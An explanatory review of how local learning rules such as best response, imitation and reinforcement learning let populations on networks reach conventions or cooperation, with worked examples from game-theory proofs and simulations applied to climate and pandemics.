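# Coordination without central control: whether local learning and imitation can produce the cooperation that global problems require

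## The question, the games and the ways of learning

Coordination without central control occurs when the members of a population align their behaviour although nobody directs them. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement sort themselves into lanes, and speakers of a language use the same names for most things, though no committee chose them. Economists, biologists, physicists and computer scientists study how this happens, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's gain depends on what others do.

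Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, start from the observation that regulation steers many man-made systems into a good state. In some cases, though, nobody can supervise the whole system, and people's willingness to cooperate locally does not guarantee that they will coordinate. They often do anyway, and the two physicists ask which local processes make this happen. They say the answer matters for pandemics, climate change and the emergence of language. Language is the encouraging case, since large populations do settle on shared words. The matter is still open for pandemics and climate change, because no world government can order every country to cut emissions and a health ministry's power stops at the border. The general question is whether agents who learn only from their neighbours or their own experience can be relied on to reach outcomes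 that are good for all.

A population can do well on one part of that question and badly on another, so four tests are needed. The first is whether the members end up doing the same thing or stay divided. The second is whether they agree on the better option, because a whole population can settle on something that leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative. The third is how quickly they agree. Cases in an epidemic can double within days, so an agreement that takes decades to form is then of little use. The fourth is whether cooperation survives when each member would gain by leaving the effort to others.

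### Two games

In game theory, a game specifies the choices available to each player and the payoff each player receives for every combination of choices. In the first game, each player chooses A or B. Each table entry is the payoff to the player whose choice is shown on the left.

| | The other plays A | The other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Plays B** | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A is like a new file format and B is like an old one. The new format works best between two people who have it and fails completely with anyone else. The old one works fairly well between two people who use it and partly works with someone who has switched to the new one.

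This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. Two outcomes, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B, are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. A population that reaches either one has a convention, a behaviour that everyone follows because everyone else does.

Which option earns more depends on how many others have chosen it. Suppose a share *p* of the population plays A and a player meets its members at random. Playing A earns *p* on average, and playing B earns 0.5*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), or 0.7 − 0.2*p*. A therefore earns more only if *p* > 0.7 − 0.2*p*, which means *p* > 7/12, or about 58%. Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in the preprint of the same paper, derive the general condition, which these numbers illustrate. A player who switches alone to A in an all-B population loses 0.7, while one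 who switches alone to B in an all-A population loses 0.5. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 0.7/1.2.

If everyone chooses A, each player earns 1, against 0.7 if everyone chooses B, so A is the better convention. B is safer, because a player who expects the others to split evenly between the two earns 0.5 on average from A and 0.6 from B. Game theorists call A payoff-dominant and B risk-dominant. Buskens and Snijders (2016), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, trace these terms to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and describe the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one people are more likely to choose when they are less certain what the other will do. A population that starts evenly split is below the 58% mark, so B pays more, and every player who moves to B makes A less attractive to the rest.

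Two related games appear in the literature. In one, both conventions give the same payoff, as with driving on the left or the right, so the only questions are whether players agree and how quickly. In the other, the stag hunt, a player who plays safe gets a higher payoff when the other player tries for the better outcome than when both play safe. In the table above, playing safe yields 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the game shown there is, by Raducha and San Miguel's definition, a coordination game but not a stag hunt.

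The second game is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of costly cooperation. A player who cooperates bears a cost *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, where *b* > *c* > 0.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Defects** | *b* | 0 |

Defecting saves a player *c* whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn nothing, although each would earn *b* − *c* if both cooperated. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each, and either could earn 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. This game is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

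The prisoner's dilemma has no equivalent of the coordination game's 58% mark. Once enough players in the coordination game have chosen A, self-interest keeps them there and draws in the rest, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma gets a higher payoff by defecting even if everyone else cooperates. Showing that local learners can agree on a word or a file format is therefore no evidence that they will keep cooperating when each would gain by defecting.

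Global problems resemble both games in part. A country that cuts its emissions bears the expense while the whole world shares the benefit, as in the second table. Countries that must pick a common plug for charging electric cars face something close to the game in the first. *Coordination without communication* (Milburn and Ringsmuth, 2026) draws the same distinction between aligning behaviour and making a sacrifice for the common good. It notes that people often regard pandemics and climate change as failures of cooperation, but that large failures can also arise without widespread defection, when local actions are only weakly and indirectly connected to the state of the whole system.

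### Four ways of learning

A game defines the payoffs for each combination of choices but not how players revise their choices, and Raducha and San Miguel stress that the revision rule shapes the outcome as much as the payoffs do. In models of this kind, the players, or agents, are linked in a network. Each agent plays the game with every agent it is linked to, called its neighbours, and adds up the payoffs. The number of neighbours is the agent's connectivity. Agents reconsider their choices from time to time.

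For example, an agent with four neighbours currently plays B. Two of its neighbours play A and two play B, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. One of the neighbours playing A earns 3 because all its other partners also play A. The other neighbour playing A earns 1 because only one of its partners plays A.

Under best response, an agent chooses the option with the higher payoff given what its neighbours are doing now. Here A would yield 2 and B yields 2.4, so the agent stays with B. It would switch only once three neighbours chose A, since A would then yield 3 and B 2.2. Economists favour this rule because it describes a rational but short-sighted agent, who does not consider that the neighbours may change too.

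Under copy-the-best, the agent makes the opposite move. It copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than it does. The neighbour with 3 plays A, so the agent switches to A. Its own earnings then fall from 2.4 to 2, because A works in that neighbour's surroundings but not yet in its own. But the switch raises the earnings of its two neighbours who play A by 1 each, which makes A look better to others who can see them. If everyone plays with everyone, all agents have the same surroundings, and copy-the-best and best response lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices only where neighbourhoods differ, and in Raducha and San Miguel's simulations the difference between the two rules can decide which convention wins.

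Under proportional imitation, agents copy less readily. The agent picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earns more, copies it with a probability equal to the difference in earnings divided by the largest possible difference. With four neighbours, earnings range from 0 to 4, so the divisor can be 4. If the agent picks the neighbour earning 3, it switches to A with probability 0.6/4, or 15%. It does not switch if it picks the poorer neighbour on A or a neighbour on B. Since the chance of picking the successful neighbour is one in four, the overall chance of a switch is just under 4%. Biologists use the same rule, usually called replicator dynamics, to describe how genes spread when fitter types leave more copies of themselves.

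An agent using reinforcement learning doesn't need to observe others. It repeats actions that have brought it reward. In a simple version, it estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate slightly after each round. Suppose it values A at 0.55 and B at 0.6. It plays B, meets a partner who plays A, and receives 0.5. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new result, B drops from 0.6 to 0.59, which is still higher than A. The agent must also occasionally try the action with the lower estimate, or it would never discover that A has become more rewarding since its neighbours adopted it. In simulations for *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* (2016), pairs of agents that learned from their own rewards mostly agreed on one option after a thousand rounds, and slightly more often on the better one. Agreement is much easier for two agents who play each other repeatedly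 than for a large population.

The rules differ in what an agent has to know:

| Rule | What the agent uses | Move in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | The payoff table and the neighbours' current choices | Stays with B |
| Copy-the-best | The choices and earnings of all visible neighbours | Switches to A |
| Proportional imitation | The choice and earnings of one random neighbour | Switches to A with a chance of about 4% |
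| Reinforcement learning | Its own past rewards | Stays with B, at a lower estimate |

None of these demands is easy to meet outside a model. People seldom know the full payoff table, and they often see what a neighbour does without seeing the resulting payoff.

So far the agent has observed the same agents it plays with, but the two groups can differ. A farmer may share a water supply with one village and watch on a screen how farmers elsewhere are doing. Raducha and San Miguel keep the groups identical in their own simulations but point to other models that separate them, including one in which agents play only with those nearby but imitate agents further away. The separation can matter a good deal for copying. Suppose an agent's four neighbours all play B. It earns 2.8 by playing B too, and if it sees only these neighbours, it has no example of A to copy. If it also sees a distant agent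 earning 4 in an all-A neighbourhood, copy-the-best makes it switch to A, where it earns nothing because its neighbours still play B. It will stay on A as long as it can see the distant agent's success. If its neighbours see the same example and switch too, its earnings will rise above 2.8, but if they don't, it will continue to earn nothing.

### Local learning, local institutions and central control

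From here on, local learning refers to all four rules, in which an agent changes its behaviour using only its own results or what it sees of a few others. Central control means a body that sees the whole population and can set or enforce what its members do. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, herders who share a pasture may agree on a limit, count one another's animals and fine anyone who exceeds it. They do this without a ministry, but they are doing more than adjusting to their neighbours, because the fine changes the payoffs. A locally made institution is a rule of this kind, with monitoring or penalties that the affected people set up themselves.

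Writers who praise "bottom-up" solutions often fail to distinguish learning through imitation and experience from building local institutions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's well-known examples of successfully shared resources, discussed in a later section, involve locally made institutions, so they cannot show what imitation and experience achieve alone. *Source-sink behavioural dynamics limit institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (2022) argues that large changes in behaviour are slow or unpredictable without the support of institutions, and that no serious proposal on climate change relies on the spread of voluntary behaviour alone. Institutions also depend on changes in behaviour, as new policy often follows a broad change in what people believe and do. This happened with civil rights and gay marriage.

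Learning from one's own results has a further weakness when the shared resource is very large. Fishermen can notice a shrinking catch and hold back. But *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* (2021) gives the clean atmosphere, global biodiversity and public healthcare in a pandemic as examples of resources so large that users may notice no response to what they take until the system passes a critical point and changes abruptly. Without an earlier response, an agent that learns only from its own rewards would have no reason to take less before that point.

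### Order without design, and the case against trusting it

The idea that useful order can arise without a designer is much older than these models. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume set out to explain how people came to respect one another's possessions. He used the analogy of two men who row a boat together without promising each other anything, as summarised in UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. In the same way, the rule about possessions develops gradually as people see what happens when someone breaks it, until each has "a confidence of the future regularity of their conduct". Hume compared the process to the growth of languages and of money.

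David Lewis turned this into a definition in his book *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring coordination problem that nearly everyone follows and expects the others to follow, and that each person prefers to follow if the others do. People don't have to agree to a convention; they only need mutual expectations, which come from past conduct. A convention can be a poor one under this definition, since everyone choosing B meets all of its conditions.

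The economist Friedrich Hayek made a stronger claim for unplanned order in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. This is not quite local learning, because prices give everybody a summary of information from the whole market. Milburn and Ringsmuth object that this works only if all agents can see prices and those prices reliably reflect conditions such as scarcity. Greenhouse gas emissions had no price for most of industrial history.

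Hume himself did not think that convention was enough to keep order in society. In his essay "Of the Origin of Government", he judged from experience that government keeps order much better, in part because those in office usually have a visible interest in administering justice impartially. Convention is enough for the two rowers because each sees every stroke the other makes, and both notice at once if one stops.

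The best-known argument against trusting uncoordinated choice concerns a pasture open to all. In Hardin (1968), *The Tragedy of the Commons*, each herdsman receives the gain from every animal he adds, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage worth 2, spread evenly over ten herdsmen. The owner gains 0.8 overall, but the ten together lose 1. Every herdsman therefore has the same reason to keep adding animals. Hardin concluded, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." This situation is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and his conclusion follows unless something else changes the payoffs, as locally made institutions can. In a later restatement, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons".

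Populations can also get stuck in bad outcomes when nobody is taking advantage of anybody else. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, argue against the view that human culture, having adapted to deserts and the Arctic, will adapt to a warming climate if left to itself. A practice is adaptive in the evolutionary sense if someone who dropped it would do worse under present local conditions, but everyone may still be worse off than they could be. Cycles of revenge persist because a person who opts out may fare worse than one who carries on. Barrett and Armstrong think that emissions may have the same structure, with every actor doing what is best given the available choices. They accept that formal models can produce practices that benefit a whole group, typically by adding competition between groups, but think such outcomes are likely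 only in very special circumstances.

A third worry is that the conditions under which older conventions formed no longer hold. Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021), in *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, point out that social networks are now far larger and carry detailed information over great distances at low cost, with consequences that nobody understands well. In the terms used above, technology has changed whom people observe much faster than it has changed whom they depend on. Companies built the main platforms to hold attention, an aim that does not favour accurate information or sustainable behaviour. The University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021) says that averting catastrophe will take rapid and effective collective responses, and that it is unknown whether human social dynamics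 will yield them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, whose researchers advise policymakers before they fully understand the system.

Their argument gives reasons to doubt that past successes will be repeated, but no proof that unguided populations will fail. They do not assume that a return to smaller, more local networks would be safe either. When Cheong and Jones urged an immediate reduction in scale, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, asked whether any large society had ever done so voluntarily, and warned that sudden shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. They also had little faith in exhortation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had called for basic public health measures about as loudly and unanimously as one could imagine,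 but failed to mobilise political leaders and public opinion.

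## Proofs about which convention local learners reach

Economists have proved which convention a population of local learners reaches in simple models. Most of the proofs concern the coordination game, in which A is the better convention and B the safer one. The answer changes with the network and the learning rule, sometimes completely.

### When everybody meets everybody

Players who always give a best response never leave a convention once they reach it, so the starting point decides which one they get. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) added mistakes to this model. In each round, every player has a small chance of departing from the learning rule, perhaps by accident or as an experiment. Occasionally, enough players do so at once to move the population from one convention to the other. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends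 nearly all its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

Suppose each of 100 players plays with the other 99, and A is a player's best response only if at least 58 of the others play A. If everyone plays B, at least 58 players must switch to A by mistake in the same round before anyone follows them. If everyone plays A, 42 mistakes in the same round are enough to make B the best response for the rest. If each player errs in one round out of 100, 42 players err in the same round about once in 10⁵⁶ rounds, and 58 do so about once in 10⁸⁸. Over a long enough period, the population spends about 10³² times as long playing B as playing A.

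At one round per second, that period is longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so a group that started on A at the Big Bang would still be on A. A larger group would take even longer to switch, because the number of mistakes needed grows in proportion to the number of players. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys these results and repeats an example from Mailath and colleagues, the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard its layout as inefficient, but it has so many users that independent slips would not replace it in any reasonable time.

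H. Peyton Young also published a proof in 1993 that the safer convention prevails in the long run. His proof holds even when players see only a random sample of past rounds. James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected in 1996 that the result depends on how people err. Suppose that players on B still err once in 100 rounds, but that players on A are satisfied and err only once in 10,000. The 42 mistakes needed to leave A are then as unlikely as 84 under B. Leaving B takes only 58, so A becomes the long-run convention.

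Adding an option that nobody would choose on purpose can also overturn the prediction, as Weidenholzer explains, drawing on work by Kim and Wong. In one example, a third option, C, earns its user −300 against any partner, and costs the partner 100 if the partner plays A and 200 if the partner plays B. If one player in an all-B population plays C by mistake, each of the others can earn a total of −100 from A or −131.4 from B. They all switch to A, so one mistake is enough to move the population from B to A, compared with 58 without C.

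### Neighbours on a ring

Most people deal with only a few others. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) studies players who meet only a small set of neighbours. Its best-known example is a ring. In the simplest version, each player plays only with the two players beside them.

If everyone on a ring of 100 plays A and two adjacent players switch to B by mistake, each of them then has one neighbour playing A and one playing B. So does the A player on either side of the pair. With neighbours evenly split, B yields an average of 0.6 per neighbour and A yields 0.5, so the pair stay with B and the players beside them switch to it. B gains two more players each round and takes over the ring in 49 rounds. If each player errs once in 100 rounds on average, some adjacent pair will err together about once in 100 rounds, so the change from A to B takes around 150 rounds in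 total instead of 10⁵⁶.

A ring of a million players takes hardly longer, because about a hundred such pairs appear in different places in every round. After 200 rounds, B has reached about 98% of the players. An all-B ring is very hard to leave, and at least every second player would have to make a mistake in the same round for that to happen. A group of A players shrinks from both ends, for the same reason that a group of B players grows, and a single surviving pair of B players can spread B through the whole ring again.

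Local contact therefore makes agreement far faster, but the players agree on the option that pays 0.7 instead of 1. According to Weidenholzer, the ring also removes most of the doubts about the long-run theory. The number of mistakes needed to reach B stays the same however large the ring is, while the number needed to leave B grows with the ring. In a large enough population, changing the exact pattern of mistakes or adding bad options doesn't change the result. Players settle on the safer convention both on the ring and in a population where everyone meets everyone, though with three or more options the two populations can settle on different conventions.

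On a square grid, where each player has four neighbours, B spreads less smoothly. A player needs two neighbours on B before B becomes the better choice. A rectangular block of B players surrounded by A players stays as it is, because each A player along its edge has only one B neighbour and each B player at a corner still has two. This changes when an A player next to the block switches to B by mistake. The players on either side then have two B neighbours and switch too, and the rest of the row follows one by one. Ellison proved in later work that B is again the long-run convention and that the time to reach it does not grow with the population. Lawrence Blume found that B is also the long-run convention on a grid when players make mistakes less often if they would lose more payoff.

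### How far a behaviour can spread from a small group

On the ring, two players can convert everyone to B. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied when a behaviour can spread from a finite group through an infinite population whose members choose best responses to their neighbours. This depends on the share of a player's neighbours who must have adopted the behaviour before adopting it is the player's best response. This threshold is 58% for A and 42% for B. Morris proved that no behaviour with a threshold above one half can spread in this way on any network, so A cannot.

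Counting the links between adopters and everyone else shows why. On a grid where each player has four neighbours, a player adopts A only after three neighbours have. The player's links to those three then stop counting and the link to the fourth starts counting, so the total falls by two. A group of A players with 20 links to outsiders can therefore gain at most ten more players, even if nobody switches back. A player adopts B once two neighbours have, which leaves the total unchanged, so B can keep spreading.

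Under the theorem, A can still survive where it is already widespread. Changing the payoffs could also help A, because the threshold depends on them. If a player on A earned 0.2 instead of nothing with a partner on B, A's threshold would fall to 50%. With anything more than 0.2, A would be both the better and the safer convention. For example, a new file format has this kind of advantage if its users can still open some of the old files.

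Even a behaviour with a threshold below one half spreads from a small group only on some networks. Morris found that it spreads most easily where the number of people within reach grows slowly with each further step. On a ring, each step adds only two people, while in a network of random friendships the number multiplies. Similarly, Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found that players adopt an innovation quickly on poorly connected, low-dimensional networks such as grids, and slowly on well-connected ones such as random networks.

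The reverse is true of a virus, which long-distance links help spread because a single contact can be enough to infect someone. A person deciding whether to adopt a new standard considers what all their contacts use, and a distant contact probably still uses the old one.

The network matters much less if an innovation is attractive enough. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2014), Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young derived limits on how long an innovation takes to spread, and these hold for every network, whatever its size. If the innovation pays at least 150% more than the old option and players err at least 5% of the time, it becomes widespread in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. Mismatched partners earn nothing in their game, so an innovation that pays 2.5 against 1 is worth adopting once 29% of one's neighbours have it. The result therefore covers innovations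 that are safer as well as better. It does not cover A, which pays only 43% more than B and is worth adopting only once 58% of one's neighbours have it.

Populations can also fail to agree. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies random networks in which agents differ in the share of neighbours who must adopt before they will. Full adoption is the best outcome and is often stochastically stable, but agents who give best responses or learn from past rewards can get stuck in one of a vast number of stable states in which only some have adopted. These results rely on methods from statistical physics and are not rigorously proved. As in the case with 100 players, local learners may never reach the convention that would win in the long run.

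Disagreement can persist even when the options are equally good and nobody has anything to lose by conforming. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies players who exchange messages with others up to a fixed number of steps away, then choose one of two equivalent actions. On a long line, people far enough apart share no information, so they can't all match. Most neighbours can still match if the line is divided into communities. If messages travel ten steps, a leader in the middle of each block of 21 people can toss a coin and tell the others the result. Only one link in 21 then joins two communities, and half of those links join people who chose differently, so about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs fail to match.

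This works on networks that can be divided into communities of limited size with few links between them. Many models of social networks, with mostly local ties and some long-distance shortcuts, can't be divided this way. Hutchcroft and colleagues proved that neighbours on these networks must mismatch at a rate well above zero whatever strategies they follow, even if they set self-interest aside. The result concerns what players can achieve with information from a limited distance, not how they learn. The limit would disappear if messages had time to cross the whole network, which may take only a few steps where there are shortcuts.

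### Copying can favour the better convention

Best response favours B because players weigh the chance of meeting someone who plays the other option. Players who copy the highest earner ignore that risk, which can reverse the outcome.

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996). In their model, players are randomly paired anew each round. Weidenholzer gives a simplified version in which everyone copies the highest earner in the population. Suppose 100 players are on B and two of them switch to A by mistake. If these two are paired with each other, each earns 1, which is more than anyone can earn on B, and the others copy them. With one mistake per 100 choices, this happens about once in 200 rounds. Returning to B is much harder, because a single pair of A players is enough to keep A the highest-earning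 choice. At least 50 players would have to switch to B by mistake before every A player could end up with a B partner.

The population reaches A because the copiers notice the two A players who earned 1 and overlook the A players who met a B partner and earned nothing. This isn't local learning, however, since every player must be able to see the top earner, wherever that person is. The result also depends on random pairing. The learning rule that Mailath and colleagues originally used was also a form of copying, as Weidenholzer points out, but their players all met one another and ended up on B.

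On a ring, the outcome depends on how far the copiers can see. Where a stretch of A players meets a stretch of B players, their earnings per neighbour are as follows:

| Inner A player | A player at the border | B player at the border | Inner B player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If players see only adjacent neighbours, the A player at the border sees an A neighbour earning 1 and a B neighbour earning 0.6, and stays with A. The B player at the border sees an A neighbour earning 0.5 and a B neighbour earning 0.7, and stays with B. Only a mistake can move the border. Mistakes slightly favour B, because two adjacent B players can survive among A players, whereas A needs a group of three. Two A players among B players would each earn 0.5, see a B neighbour earning 0.6 and switch. B therefore wins in the long run, as it does under best response.

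Now suppose players still play only with adjacent neighbours but can see two steps away. The B player at the border sees the inner A player earning 1 and switches to A. The switch lowers the player's earnings from 0.6 to 0.5, so a player choosing the best response would switch back, but a copier stays with A because it can see a neighbour earning 1. In the next round the next B player switches too, and the first one's earnings rise to 1. A spreads by one player per round at each end, and three adjacent A players are enough to start the spread.

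Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, proved a general version for networks of any shape. If players can see beyond the people they play with, and interaction is not too global, only the better convention can spread from a small group to everyone. In a finite network, interaction is not too global when the number of neighbourhoods that fit without overlapping exceeds the number of players in the smallest neighbourhood.

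Copiers who see only their own partners can also reach A if they have enough partners. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, considered rings on which each player has *k* partners on either side. With *k* = 2, four adjacent A players are enough to start the spread of A. The middle two each have three A partners out of four and earn 0.75 per partner. A B player next to the group of four can see one of these two, and no B player it can see earns more than 0.7 per partner, so it switches to A.

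The proof requires a ring of more than 4*k*² players, so more than 16 for *k* = 2. A ring of 100 meets this condition only up to *k* = 4. Having a few more partners than the two adjacent players helps A, but with very many partners the ring becomes like a population in which everyone meets everyone, and B wins. The size condition is stricter than necessary, since the better convention also prevailed in many of the simulations in *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* that violated it. In a wider set of simulations in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021), more interaction generally made agreement on the better convention less likely.

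The next table compares the models for 100 players, using the payoffs of the coordination game. The last column gives roughly how many rounds pass before the winning convention first gains a foothold in a population that plays the other one, if each player errs in 1% of rounds.

| Who plays with whom, and the rule | Mistakes that start a move from A to B | Mistakes that start a move from B to A | Long-run winner | Rounds to a foothold |
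|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone, best response | 42 | 58 | B | 10⁵⁶ |
| Ring, adjacent neighbours, best response | 1 or 2 | 50 | B | 100 |
| Random pairs, copying the top earner anywhere | 50 | 2 | A | 200 |
| Ring, adjacent neighbours, copying among them | 2 | 3 | B | 100 |
| Ring, two partners on each side, copying among them | At least 25 | 4 | A | 1 million |
| Ring, adjacent neighbours, copying from up to two steps away | At least 34 | 3 | A | 10,000 |

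On the ring, copying gets the population to A more slowly than best response gets it to B, because more neighbours have to err at the same time before others can see their success. A larger ring has more places where this can happen, so the first such group appears sooner. How long a round lasts depends on the behaviour. People can reconsider a word in every conversation, but a power company may reconsider what kind of plant to use only once in decades.

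The results for copying are also more fragile than those for best response. Chen, Chow and Wu (2012), in *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency*, returned to the ring with adjacent neighbours but made one option both better and safer. Even then, the other option or a lasting mixture of the two could emerge. Ille (2014), in *The dynamics of norms and conventions under local interactions and imitation*, found by contrast that players on a grid who copy their most successful neighbour are very likely, under certain conditions, to agree on the better convention even though it is riskier.

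### Choosing one's partners

In the models so far, players can change what they do but not whom they deal with. Jeffrey Ely's model has two islands and lets players move between them. If everyone lives on one island and plays B, a single player can, by mistake, move to the empty island and play A. Anyone who follows earns 1 instead of 0.7, so the others soon move too. One mistake is enough to reach the better convention, A, because players can now leave partners who play B instead of adapting to them.

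Limits on movement weaken the effect. Weidenholzer describes a version by Ahmed Anwar in which each island has a limited capacity. With the payoffs used here and 200 players, B prevails on both islands if each has room for fewer than about 117. With more room, the long-run outcome is A on one island and B on the other. The players on the B island get the worse convention because the A island is always full and they can't move there.

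Reducing players' payoffs for each link they form can have the same effect as letting them move. Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo study this in a model where players choose their partners. If the reduction is small, everyone links to everyone and B becomes the convention. In the version that Weidenholzer presents, A becomes the convention in a large population once the reduction exceeds 0.2 per link, because players become more selective about linking to people who choose differently. These results apply to cases such as messaging apps, where people can leave one group for another. They offer less hope for climate change, because countries can't leave the atmosphere they share.

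### Limits that hold for every learning rule

The proofs about A and B concern one kind of game. To rely on local learning in general, one would want a rule that leads to a stable outcome in any game. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell examined whether such a rule could exist in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003). They called a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Best response and reinforcement learning are uncoupled, but copying a high earner isn't, because it depends on what someone else earns.

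Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule, meaning one under which each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if behaviour changes smoothly and without randomness. Even players who know everything about past behaviour can fail to reach one, because an equilibrium depends on everybody's payoffs at once. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve random search, and these can reach an equilibrium, though they may take a very long time.

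In *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010), Hart and Yishay Mansour measured how long players take to reach an equilibrium by counting the information they must pass to one another, through their actions or otherwise, if each starts out knowing only their own payoffs. In the worst case, this amount grows exponentially with the number of players. A hundred players with two options each have about 10³⁰ combinations of choices, and for some games no shortcut avoids a search on that scale.

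Players need much less information to reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it. The amount needed grows only as a power of the number of players, so it remains manageable in larger groups.

In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023), Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove dropped the assumption that players ignore one another's payoffs. They considered fixed rules that determine the players' next behaviour from their present behaviour, without chance, and proved that in some games no such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Those games are unusual, since small changes to their payoffs would remove the features the proof relies on. But a related result covers a wider range of games, in which no such rule can always get close even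 to an approximate equilibrium.

These theorems rule out a method that works in every case. They don't imply that local learners will fail in a particular case, and players in the coordination game often converge quickly. But reaching a Nash equilibrium wouldn't be enough, since everyone playing B is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Rules designed to find the best outcome

An engineer can give every agent in a system the same rule, even one that people would be unlikely to adopt on their own. Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young designed such a rule in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (2012). Each agent observes only its own payoffs. In almost every game that has a Nash equilibrium without randomised choices, the agents spend most of their time in the one with the highest total payoff, provided they experiment rarely enough.

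Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao proposed a simpler rule in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (2014). Each agent remembers an action, the payoff it last accepted from that action, and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The rule works as follows:

1. A content agent repeats its action, apart from very rare experiments. If it gets the payoff it remembers, it changes nothing.
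2. If a content agent experiments, or its payoff changes because another agent did something new, it either accepts the new action and payoff or becomes discontent. The higher the payoff, the more likely it is to accept.
3. A discontent agent picks an action at random in each round. It then accepts the result and becomes content with the same payoff-dependent probability, or keeps searching.

An agent accepts a payoff *u* with probability ε^(1−*u*), where ε is a small number and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take two agents in the coordination game, with all payoffs halved to keep them below 1, and let ε be 0.01. If both have just tried A, each earns 0.5 and accepts with a probability of 10%, so both accept 1% of the time. If both have tried B, each earns 0.35 and accepts with a probability of 5%, so both accept 0.25% of the time. The search therefore ends on A about four times as often as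 on B. If ε is one millionth, the ratio is about 60 to 1.

This reliability takes a long time to achieve. A content agent experiments with probability ε^*c*, and the proof requires *c* to be at least the number of agents. With two agents, *c* = 3 and ε = 0.01, each content agent experiments once in a million rounds. If the pair settles on B, about half a million rounds pass before it starts searching again. With 100 agents and the same ε, each would experiment at most once in 10²⁰⁰ rounds. An engineer can make agents experiment more often, but then the proof no longer applies.

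The rule also requires that any group of agents can affect the payoff of at least one agent outside it. If this holds, the agents mostly choose the actions with the highest total payoff, even when those actions aren't a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma they would mostly cooperate. Marden, Young and Pao had in mind applications such as wind farms, where a turbine can reduce the wind that reaches the turbines behind it. A turbine will follow whatever rule the engineer installs, but a person in the prisoner's dilemma would gain by abandoning the rule.

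## Simulations of coordination on networks

Most of the proofs cover networks regular enough to analyse mathematically and describe where a population ends up given unlimited time. A simulation can follow agents on an irregular network from a particular starting point and record where they stop and how long they take, but its results cover only the cases the modeller runs.

### Three learning rules on random networks

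Raducha and San Miguel typically simulated 1,000 agents on random networks in which every agent had the same number of neighbours. Each agent started on A or B with equal probability. The program picked one agent at a time, had it play with its neighbours and let it revise its choice, until the population settled. Agents made no mistakes. Raducha and San Miguel compared proportional imitation, best response and copy-the-best, with 500 runs per setting when A and B were equally good and 100 when they were not.

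When the options were equally good, agents with three neighbours each never reached full agreement under any rule, even though the network was connected. Proportional imitation and best response began to produce full agreement at four neighbours. From five upwards, proportional imitation always succeeded, while best response still failed in some runs with five, seven, nine or eleven neighbours. This difference between odd and even numbers disappeared on networks where some agents had more neighbours than others, so it seems to come from the unusual regularity of a network in which every agent has the same number.

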